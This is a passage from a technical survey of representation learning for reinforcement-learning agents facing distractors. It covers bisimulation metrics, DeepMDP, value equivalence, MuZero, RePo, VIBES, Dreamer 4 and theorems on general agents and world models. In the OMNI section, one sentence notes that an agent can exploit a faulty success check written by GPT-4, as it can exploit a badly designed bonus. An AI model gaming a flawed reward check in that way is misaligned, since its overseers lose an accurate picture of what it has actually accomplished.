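DBC consistently did worst of the seven methods, and both baselines did well. SimSR was best when the agent received numerical observations, and RAP was best on most image tasks. But RAP's published settings, which Luo and colleagues used, almost switch off the metric learning. RAP measures the distance between two latent states by their lengths plus the angle between them, and these settings multiply the angle by one millionth.

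Greyscale video, the usual test for metric methods since DBC, was hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP, which weakens the earlier evidence that a metric is needed to cope with it. The hardest background was random noise, redrawn for every pixel at each step. On Atari games, driving videos had hurt performance more than noise, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the kind of task explains the difference. All methods struggled when tested on photographs that had not appeared in training. A single photograph stays fixed throughout training, which does little to teach an encoder that the background can change.

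Layer normalisation explained much of the difference between methods. This operation shifts and rescales the numbers in each latent state to a standard average and spread, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The image encoders already had it, but the encoders for numerical input did not. Luo and colleagues added it on six tasks with numerical input, and these are the average returns across the six:

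| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DBC with capped latent states | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

SimSR did not improve, probably because it already scales every latent state to length 1. DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR, although it uses no metric. SimSR also trains its encoder by self-prediction, and its performance in noisy tasks depended heavily on that.

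The study covers only continuous control, mostly locomotion, with one learning algorithm. It also leaves out the curiosity bonus and inverse dynamics that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had added to DBC, so it doesn't test their remedy for sparse rewards.

Its most direct test trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. Since this encoder did not influence the agent's behaviour, every method learned from the same kind of experience. The metrics filtered out some of the noise, but self-prediction alone filtered out more. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement, and computing it took about as long as self-prediction.

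## Keeping what predicts reward and the next state

Self-prediction outperformed the metric losses in the test by Luo and colleagues. It belongs to a family of methods that evaluate a latent state by what a model can predict from it. DeepMDP, one of the baselines in that study, requires the model to predict both the reward and the next latent state correctly. Other methods require correct predictions of only rewards and values, so their encoders may discard more. An encoder can meet any of these requirements whether it ignores or stores a film playing in the background. Two later methods therefore also limit how much information the latent state can carry.

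### Reward and the next latent state

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained an encoder $\phi$ alongside two models that receive the latent state and an action. One predicts the reward, and the other predicts the distribution of the next latent state. Their errors are

$$L_R = \big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)$$

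where the bars mark the learned models, $\phi P$ is the distribution of latent states that the encoder produces from the real next observations, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance.

If both errors are small everywhere, an agent can trust the values it computes in the latent space. Let $Q$ be the real return from taking an action and then following a policy, and $\bar Q$ the model's estimate. For policies that act on the latent state and have smooth values, Gelada and colleagues proved that

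$$\big|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big| \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $K$ limits how steeply the model's values change across the latent space. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 10$ and both errors at 0.001, the estimate is off by at most 1.09, when rewards between 0 and 1 allow returns of up to 100. The bound uses the largest errors over all states, which nobody can measure in a large world. A second version uses average errors on the states that the policy visits, so the values may still be wrong in places where the policy rarely goes.

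In a test of what the encoder keeps, an agent in a small world earned reward for running clockwise around a track. One version had four identical tracks, and the agent started on a random one and could not switch. The encoder gave almost the same latent state to matching positions on different tracks. It lost nothing useful, because which track the agent is on does not affect future reward.

Adding the two losses to a standard agent improved its score on almost all of 60 Atari games. Predicting the next latent state worked better than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next image. A loss that trained only for correct values at the next step tended to hurt this agent's performance.

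The two losses compete, because the next latent state is easiest to predict when the encoder collapses, mapping every observation to the same state. Gelada and colleagues found that training initially settled near an all-zero latent state. It escaped within a few thousand updates in the track world, but they report that escaping is often much harder in Atari. The version that Luo and colleagues tested takes its prediction target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so training can't lower the error just by changing the target.

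That study also included a harder kind of noise, in which a fixed random matrix mixed the robot's state with random numbers, so every number the agent received contained some of both. All seven methods did worse as the noise grew, but DeepMDP and SimSR held up relatively well. When a separate encoder learned by self-prediction, adding reward prediction barely improved its filtering. Reward prediction may still be useful, since an encoder can have a high denoising factor and still lack information the task needs.

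### Only rewards and values

A planner that compares average returns doesn't need to know exactly where an action leads. Suppose a lever sends the agent to an empty room or to a room with a prize of 2, with equal probability, and a third room holds a prize of 1. A model that always predicts the third room gets the average prize right, so an agent that plans with it will make the same choices as one that plans with the correct model. DeepMDP would penalize this model because it predicts the wrong room.

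Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. One step of planning starts with a guess $v$ of how good each state is and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s'}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies $\pi$ and functions $v$, if this step gives the same result with both.

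The choice of functions determines what a model may get wrong. The model of the lever passes if the only function is the prize in each room. It fails if we add a function that is 1 in the empty room and 0 elsewhere, because the real lever gives an average of 0.5 and the model gives 0. With 100 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 39,600 free parameters. If the chosen policies cover all four actions, each additional independent function lowers the upper limit on how many parameters remain free by 400, and 100 independent functions leave only the true model.

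This freedom is useful when a model is too small to describe everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that the usual training method, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible, can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when a small network could represent one. In two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained the usual way, and the advantage was largest for the smallest models.

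*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) goes further and requires only that a model give the correct return for each policy. Such a model can predict anything about a background that affects no policy's return. If the background is a film of 172,800 frames, at least that many wrong models meet the requirement, because a model could wrongly predict that the film freezes on any one of those frames.

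However, the result about backgrounds assumes that no policy under consideration reacts to the film. If a policy moves only while a car is on the screen, its return depends on the film, so a model must predict the film to predict that return correctly. The guarantee that planning with the model gives an optimal policy requires correct returns for every deterministic policy, including this one. To combine the two results, a designer would first have to exclude policies that react to the film, which requires knowing beforehand what is irrelevant.

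The best-known agent of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced before the theory existed. It works as follows:

1. One network turns the past observations into a hidden state.
2. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible action, and produces a reward and the next hidden state.
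3. A third network predicts the value of each hidden state and the best action there.
4. The agent searches through possible sequences of actions with these networks and then acts.
5. Training compares five steps of predictions with the rewards that followed, the actions that the search preferred, and the returns that the agent obtained.

MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the image. MuZero matched a program that knew the rules of Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 20 times a human tester's, slightly above the previous best agent's. In every game, it also beat the best earlier agent with a learned model, which predicted whole frames. These results show that an agent can plan well without redrawing images, but the games had no added distractors, so the results are little evidence of how it would cope with a distracting film.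 Grimm and colleagues later argued that MuZero's loss limits how far its model's returns can be from the correct ones.

### Why these objectives don't force the film out

In the corridor with a film on the wall, an encoder that outputs only the agent's position has zero error on both DeepMDP losses. If the film plays in order, an encoder that copies the entire image also has zero error, because the image contains the position and determines the next frame. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) point out in *RePo* that copying also satisfies the bisimulation metric, which merges equivalent states but doesn't require the encoder to merge them. Similarly, a model that predicts everything perfectly is always value equivalent.

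A representation that copies the whole observation meets this criterion even when the observation contains random static, as long as the model predicts the correct probability of every possible next image. In Gelada and colleagues' experiments, the model predicted a single next latent state, so storing static would leave a prediction error, whereas storing a film would not.

Whether an encoder drops the film therefore depends on how training happens to go. The encoder in the four-track world discarded the track, although the losses did not require it. But Zhu and colleagues found that background videos hurt TD-MPC, an agent that trains its latent model to predict values. They attribute this to a latent state that holds more than the task needs.

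Limiting the size of the latent state discourages the encoder from storing the film. If the state has room for the position or the film but not both, an encoder that stores the film loses the position and predicts rewards badly.

### A cap on what the image contributes

Zhu and colleagues' method, RePo, puts such a limit into the objective. It maximises the information that the latent states $z$ carry about the rewards, while keeping the information they take from the images below a cap $\epsilon$. Neither quantity can be computed directly, so the method replaces them with bounds:

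$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \log q(r_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})\,\|\,q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big) < \epsilon$$

RePo uses the same KL divergence as Dreamer, but it removes the image decoder and automatically adjusts the weight of the divergence during training to enforce the cap.

The cap limits some distractors much more than others. A screen that shows one of 256 random pictures at every step adds 8 bits to the divergence per step, or 4,000 bits over 500 steps. A film of 172,800 frames adds about 17 bits when the model first identifies the current frame, and almost nothing afterwards if the model can predict the rest. The cap therefore does little to discourage storing a film that the model can predict. Without a decoder, though, storing the film no longer benefits the model.

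RePo learned faster and scored higher than Dreamer, TD-MPC, DeepMDP and three other methods on six robot tasks with videos in the background. Its performance depended heavily on $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues also tested RePo on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, it reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts, while Dreamer never did.

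The encoder still performed poorly on backgrounds unlike those in training. In three tasks, retraining only the encoder on ten matched trajectories from the old and new backgrounds nearly restored the original performance within 50,000 steps.

### An adversary that receives the whole history

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, developed a method called VIBES, which replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a test of whether the latent state has lost anything useful. Training maximises

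$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t) + \log \frac{\hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid z_{<t}, o_{<t}, a_{<t})}\right]$$

The first term encourages accurate reward predictions. The second compares two predictions of the current latent state. The dynamics model in the numerator receives only the previous latent state and action. The adversary in the denominator is a separate network that also receives all earlier images and actions.

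Suppose a ball rolls left or right at a constant speed, and the latent state records its position but not its direction. The dynamics model can only give each direction a probability of 1/2. The adversary can infer the direction from earlier images and give the correct one a probability of 1. The second term is then $\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$ bit per step. If the encoder also records the direction, both predictions are perfect and the term rises to zero, the highest average it can reach against an ideal adversary.

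The film never gives the adversary an advantage. If the encoder leaves it out, seeing the film doesn't help the adversary predict the ball. If the encoder stores it, the dynamics model can predict the next frame from the latent state as well as the adversary can from the images. If the encoder stores random static, neither can predict it. The term is zero in all three cases, so unlike RePo's cap, it doesn't discourage storing static.

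Freed and colleagues proved that the best solutions group histories into bisimulation classes. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The networks can make both predictions exactly.
- Training finds a global optimum, and the adversary is ideal.
- The data cover every history and every action.
- The distribution of latent states reveals which groups of histories produced it.

The encoder they actually use can't meet the first condition. It adds bell-curve noise to each latent state, so any history could in principle produce any latent state, and exact prediction would then be possible only if the reward did not depend on the history at all. A second theorem covers this case by splitting the objective into

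$$\mathcal{L} = C - \Delta - M$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\Delta$ is the information about rewards and next latent states that the history contains and the latent state lacks, and $M$ is the error of the learned models. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore reduces what the encoder has lost, but there is no proof of how much return the remaining loss costs. Neither theorem implies that the encoder drops distractors, since putting every history in its own group also counts as a bisimulation.

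The added noise is what limits capacity. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scales them to a total length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives a maximum of

$$\frac{50}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1/50}{0.01^2}\right) \approx 191 \text{ bits per step.}$$

This is more than the 160 bits of the DreamerV3 latent state in the tests of STARWM, so a smaller latent state does not explain why VIBES resists distractors. The number of the current film frame, which takes 17 bits, would also fit easily. The likelier explanation is that VIBES has no image decoder competing for the space. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the bottleneck's role in discarding distractors.

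### Results with three kinds of distractor

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite at its easy setting, with all three distractors changing at once. They evaluated the agents on videos not used in training. The table shows average returns after 500,000 steps for VIBES, two altered versions of it and four of the ten rival methods. HRSSM adds masking and a bisimulation loss to a Dreamer-style model, and CoRe trains its latent state to be recognisable from a prediction made one step earlier.

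| Method | Mean | Ball in Cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
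| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES had the highest mean, but Reacher was the only individual task on which its lead over HRSSM was statistically significant. Reacher also accounts for more than half of the difference in the means. On Walker, CoRe did significantly better than VIBES.

The altered versions help explain why VIBES scores 424 points higher than DreamerV3. Using VIBES's architecture with a reconstruction loss gives 140 of those points, dropping the reconstruction loss gives another 189, and adding the adversary gives the remaining 95. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first two changes, although removing the adversary lowered the average score on every task.

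The researchers suspect that the adversary matters least when the world is deterministic and each image shows everything relevant. The ideal adversary can then predict the latent state perfectly apart from the fixed noise, so its term becomes a constant and has no effect on training. The adversary should matter more when a distractor hides part of the robot. On Cheetah, its advantage over the dynamics model shrank about fifteenfold during training but never disappeared.

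In Reacher, the target changes position between episodes, and the agent can't move it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods neglect the target because they favour what the agent controls. That may be true of some methods, but DreamerV3 doesn't favour controllable objects and still scored only 332. Its errors in reconstructing the moving background may have outweighed its errors on the small target. VIBES without the adversary scored 925, so predicting the reward without reconstructing the image seems to be enough to keep the target in the latent state.

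To see what the encoder had learned, the researchers recorded ten Reacher trajectories and rendered each over ten different videos. The latent states changed clearly with the trajectory but hardly at all with the video. The nearest neighbours of individual latent states often had different backgrounds and arm colours but the same position of the arm relative to the target. In some, the arm and target were rotated together, which doesn't change the best actions. The encoder had discarded the absolute angle, even though the robot's true state description includes it.

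VIBES also works on observations other than images. When controlling a simulated swimming robot with 100 links and 401 input numbers per step, VIBES learned faster and reached higher returns than DreamerV3 and the reconstruction version over four runs.

### A larger model that keeps the background

The case for discarding distractors is weaker in Realistic ManiSkill, a set of robot-arm tasks that Zhu and colleagues created. Each episode has one of 88 photographed indoor scenes as a fixed background. Freed and colleagues compared agents on two of the tasks after about 100,000 training updates. The results for the last four methods in the table come from HRSSM's developers.

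| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |
| Task Informed Abstractions | 13.8 | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDP | 7.5 | 155 | 71 |
| RePo | 1.7 | 83 | 92 |

RePo, which had done well here in its developers' own tests, came last on one task and third from last on the other. Without the adversary, VIBES failed to learn Turn Faucet in two of six runs, which suggests that the adversary makes early learning more reliable.

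The large DreamerV3 had higher averages than VIBES on both tasks. Freed and colleagues found no significant difference and say that VIBES matched DreamerV3 with a third of the parameters, but six runs per method can't establish that the two are equal. DreamerV3 also took about twice as many steps in the environment (203,000 against 100,000), so the comparison understates VIBES's data efficiency. More than half of VIBES's parameters belong to the adversary, which the agent needs only during training.

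VIBES stored much less about the background than DreamerV3 did. The researchers took 5,000 frames per run and found the five nearest neighbours of each frame's latent state, leaving out frames from the same episode. On Lift Cube, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours had the same background scene as the original frame, compared with 8% for VIBES. On Turn Faucet, the figures were 41% and 6%. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1%, so VIBES hadn't removed it completely.

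DreamerV3 thus organised much of its latent space around an irrelevant background and still learned both tasks. One plausible reason is that the test reused the 88 training scenes. Identifying one of them takes only about 6.5 bits, and a large decoder can store the pictures in its weights. The small DreamerV3 has far less room for them, and it scored 105 on Turn Faucet, compared with 851 for the large version. In this benchmark, keeping the background seems mainly to increase the parameters and data needed rather than reduce return, provided the model is large enough. The Distracting Control Suite is harder because the background and camera keep moving and the test videos are new. The same large version of DreamerV3 scored 277 there.

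## Agents whose tasks change in a large world

In the robot-arm tests of Freed and colleagues, VIBES dropped most of the background, while DreamerV3 kept it and used more than three times as many parameters. Each agent had one task. If the task can change, dropping information can hurt, because the next task may depend on something that was irrelevant to the last one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that what a model represents depends on which information is useful for prediction and decisions. An agent whose tasks change does not yet know what will be useful, but if it keeps everything, it uses capacity on noise.

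### A robot that cannot hear the doorbell

Suppose a household robot earns a reward for each cup it fetches. The doorbell sometimes rings, but ringing doesn't earn reward or move any cups. The kitchen with the bell ringing and the same kitchen in silence are therefore bisimilar, and an encoder trained only on this task can give them the same latent state without making the robot worse at fetching cups.

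The owner now asks the robot to answer the door too. Say the bell rings in one minute out of a hundred, letting a visitor in earns a reward of 1, and each walk to the door carries a penalty of 0.1. A robot that hears the bell and answers it gains 0.009 per minute on average. With the old encoder, the robot would have to go without hearing the bell. Each walk would then have an expected reward of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.1, so its best policy is never to go. More practice or a larger policy network won't help, because the encoder gives the policy the same numbers whether or not the bell is ringing.

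An encoder that keeps only what the robot controls also drops the doorbell, since the robot doesn't ring it. An encoder trained to reconstruct sound would keep the bell, but also a neighbour's radio coming through the wall. Keeping only sounds that help predict other sounds doesn't separate the two, because a ring often comes before a knock and a radio jingle comes before the news. Until someone gives the robot a task involving the door, nothing in its experience makes the bell more important than the jingle.

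### Relearning for each task

The simplest response is to retrain the encoder whenever the task changes. The microphone still picks up the ring, so the encoder can learn to keep it. Retraining RePo's encoder on ten matched trajectories nearly restored its performance with new backgrounds, but the task there had stayed the same, whereas the robot has to learn from a new reward that comes rarely. If the bell rings three times a day and the encoder needs a hundred rings, retraining takes about a month. Old recordings would shorten this if the robot had stored the raw sound rather than latent states, which never contained the ring.

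Retraining can also damage the old skill, because the cup-fetching policy depends on latent states whose meaning has just changed. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) splits the long-run error of an agent with limited capacity into two terms. One resembles forgetting, and the other resembles plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) tested continual learning in a version of Agar.io, a game in which the player steers a cell that grows by eating smaller ones. Three standard algorithms struggled, and so did three methods designed to keep networks able to learn. The paper concludes that the game's difficulties go beyond the trade-off between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones. Existing fixes for forgetting and plasticity loss may therefore not be enough to make the robot's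 relearning reliable.

### Keeping what the robot controls and adding goals

A designer could instead keep everything the robot can control and describe each task as a goal within that part of the world, such as "cup on the table" or "front door open". The robot could pursue either goal without retraining its encoder, but the owner or a separate ring detector would have to signal when to open the door.

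STARWM, the world model of Zhang and colleagues, keeps somewhat more than the controllable part, because one of its two default signals favours content that stays consistent over time. When the shape in their test world followed a predictable path instead of jumping at random, the model kept track of the shape's position through 15 imagined steps. The doorbell is neither controllable nor consistent, and reward prediction could pick it out only after the robot has earned some reward for answering the door.

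A less drastic option is to use the filter only for exploration, as Efroni and colleagues' agent does. A robot that did this could explore the house without being drawn to the radio, and its policy would still receive the sound of the bell, though it would have to learn what the ring means.

### One general model learned from video

The opposite approach is to train one large model on as much of the world as possible before choosing a task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this for Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4:

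1. One network learns to compress video frames and redraw them. Another learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers then add inputs that specify a task, and the model learns to predict which actions players took and which rewards followed.
3. The policy practises inside the model's imagination, while the model itself stays frozen.

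The parts of the network that predict the video have no access to the task inputs, so their predictions depend on the agent's actions but not on its goal. A robot whose tasks change needs this separation.

The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which had learned from about a hundred times as much video, did not regularly make anything more advanced than sticks.

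Much of what the model learned did not require the players' actions. When the researchers trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement from the full set of actions on two measures of image accuracy. When they gave it actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, it still predicted their effects fairly well in two other regions for which it had only unlabelled video (76% and 80%). A robot could similarly learn from videos of households in which doorbells ring, even without a record of what the people did.

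Results from the earlier DreamerV3 also support learning without regard to the task. Hafner and colleagues kept either the reward signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping its latent state, and found that the agent relied mostly on reconstruction. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps.

Dreamer 4 doesn't settle the conflict, though. It still learns by reconstructing pixels, so irrelevant detail takes up capacity. The researchers compensate with a model of 2 billion parameters, well over a hundred times as many as the large DreamerV3 in the robot-arm tests. It also remembers only 9.6 seconds of video, so a robot that hears the bell while upstairs could lose the ring from its context before it reached the door.

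More importantly, the 20 tasks came from events already marked in the recordings, and the reward predictor was trained on examples of those events. If no recording shows anyone answering a door, the model may still be able to simulate doors and visitors, but someone would have to supply the reward for answering the door.

These results also provide little evidence about how agents handle noisy televisions. Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recordings in which human players had already decided where to look, so it had no exploration bonus and no chance to seek out noise. The researchers also trained the model on videos of robots. People could steer the robot in the model's simulation to pick up objects and flip a bowl, but the researchers did not report a policy controlling a real robot.

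### Must a general agent have a general model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if its designers gave it no world model. They proved this by recovering the learned model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a grasp succeeds with probability 0.35, and an observer wants to find this number by giving the agent goals:

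1. The observer asks for either of two outcomes. The agent can start with action A and then have at most $k$ of its next 20 grasps succeed, or start with action B and have more than $k$ succeed.
2. The agent's first action commits it to one outcome, so it reveals which one the agent treats as more likely.
3. The observer repeats the question for different values of $k$. An ideal agent starts with B for every $k$ up to 6, and with A from 7 onwards.
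4. The switch between 6 and 7 successes out of 20 puts the probability at about 0.30 to 0.35.

Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives a complete model of the transitions. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and $\delta$ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an event with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often as the best.

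The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- Its failure rate stays within $\delta$ for the goals that the proof uses.

The last condition may matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

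The result does not cover agents that only have to reach goals in the very next step, because Richens and colleagues also proved that such an agent's policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. It also does not cover a robot that only fetches cups, since the robot pursues one kind of goal.

The theorem also doesn't require a general agent to memorize random observations. If a screen shows one of 256 random pictures, the agent has to learn the odds of each picture but doesn't have to remember which ones appeared. If no goal mentions the screen and the screen affects nothing else, the theorem applies to the rest of the world alone, and the agent doesn't have to model the screen at all. How much an agent has to model therefore depends on how wide its range of goals is. For a robot that might receive *any* goal, the theorem doesn't justify ignoring the doorbell or the radio.

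The requirement is weak for rare events, however. Suppose the bell starts to ring with probability 0.0002 at each step. With goals of depth 101, even a perfect agent's model may be off by 0.002, which is ten times that probability, so the theorem allows an agent to treat the bell as if it never rang. The bound falls below 0.0002 only for goals with about 10,000 sub-goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. Agents that act partly at random must still have learned the transitions, provided their failure rate is below one half. For agents that don't act at random, simpler goals are enough to show this. For example, if an ideal agent prefers one successful grasp to three failures in a row, but prefers two failures in a row to one success, its preferences reveal that the success probability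 is between 0.318 and 0.382.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, which seems to imply that a robot with no sensors would still need to know how its world works. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true state, so such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing it has. It also has unlimited time, so once it has chosen between the two outcomes, acting at random is good enough. The theorem might not hold if there were a penalty for delay. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know how the underlying world works. This exception matters for a household robot, because its owner can only reward it for things that somebody notices.

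### A world larger than any model

The theorem assumes a finite world whose rules stay fixed. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) opposes this assumption. As quoted in a University of Edinburgh lecture, it holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In a 2023 talk summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, Javed argued that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Algorithms that work well when the network is larger than the problem needs can then fail, and Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are more promising.

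One reason to expect the world to be larger than the agent is that the agent is part of it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and that this self-model would need to be as big as the whole agent.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, so it can run an agent. The agent takes up only a finite patch of the grid, so an agent of any size is smaller than its world.

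They also propose a goal for such an agent, *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that keeps growing more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning. Static gives no reward because both make the same error on it. But like other rewards for learning, interactivity would reward the agent for watching an endless film that it can keep learning to predict.

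Lewandowski and colleagues proved that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal in this setting. That result depends on the chosen goal, which rewards continued learning. A robot that only fetches cups in an unchanging kitchen could stop learning without losing any task reward. In their experiments, deep networks with the usual nonlinear layers had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks improved with size. The difficulty in those experiments therefore came at least partly from how the networks learn, not just from their limited capacity.

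The hypothesis and the theorem of Richens and colleagues are compatible. If competence at every long-term goal requires an accurate model of the whole world, and no agent can hold such a model, then no agent is competent at every long-term goal. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model, there is no guarantee that an agent will generalise to long tasks, and they expect it to need some learning on the job.

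The hypothesis also does not count against large models like Dreamer 4. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* lists two properties that a good test of the hypothesis should have: extra capacity should keep improving performance without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Dreamer 4 fits the first property better than the second, because its world model is already frozen when the policy practises. If the owner replaces the doorbell with a chime that was not in the recordings, a frozen model cannot learn the new sound.

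A limited agent has to choose what to learn because it cannot rely on exploring everything in advance. Viteri and colleagues proved limits on when complete exploration is feasible even in principle.

### Letting a language model choose what to learn

OMNI uses a language model to help choose an agent's tasks. In Crafter, it used GPT-3 to weed out boring ones. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that hand-written formulas for what is interesting consistently stop working once an agent optimises them, whereas a language model has learned what people find interesting from the text they write.

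The model could help the robot by proposing "answer the door when the bell rings" as a practice task before the owner asks for it. It could do this because people write about doorbells as things to respond to, and seldom write about a neighbour's radio that way. Practising the task would give the encoder a training signal to keep the ring.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next practice task, with ten runs each. The 1,364 available tasks came from BabyAI, a small grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, such as going to a red ball and then opening a door.

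| How the next task is chosen | Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | Crafter, average success on interesting and boring tasks | BabyAI, tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 3% | 1 |
| By learning progress | 52% | 42% | 4 |
| By learning progress, with boring tasks filtered out | 78% | 56% | 8 |

The language model did almost as well as a filter that the researchers wrote knowing exactly which tasks were interesting. It also worked well when they changed the kind of boring task, for example by giving one task several names ("collect wood" and "gather wood"). But its advantage in BabyAI was four more tasks out of 1,364, with an average success rate below 1%, so choosing good tasks does not by itself make an agent able to learn them.

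An experiment in a simulated kitchen used no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 received the tasks that the agent could and could not yet do, proposed new ones such as slicing a potato, and wrote code to check whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned more tasks this way than when the learning-progress method was given random tasks. People no longer have to write each reward, but GPT-4 can write a faulty check, which the agent can exploit just as it can exploit a badly designed bonus.

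*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a model write both the tasks and the code for their environments. The model can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so it works from a few related ones. A separate check, which compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive, is then used to determine whether the task is interestingly new.

In both systems, the language model evaluates tasks and does not filter observations. The Crafter agent still learned from images, and GPT-3's suggestions would not have removed a film playing in the background. If a language model proposed the doorbell task, the robot would have a reason to listen, but its encoder would still have to separate the ring from the radio.

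The language model's context is also limited. OMNI-EPIC's whole archive does not fit in it, so an irrelevant entry can take the place of a relevant one. The same would apply to a language model agent, such as one that reads web pages and decides where to click. An advertisement on the page takes up context much as a film takes up space in a latent state.

But this resembles only the distractor problem. Such an agent receives no exploration bonus while it works, so it isn't rewarded for staying on a page that changes unpredictably. If irrelevant text leads it to the wrong button, it has misused what it read. Subtracting unpredictable error from the reward, the remedy for a noisy television, wouldn't help because there is no bonus to correct. The closer parallel is the robot whose microphone picks up both the bell and the radio. Unlike the robot, the language model receives the owner's request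 as part of its input, so it can use the request to tell what matters without first earning any reward.
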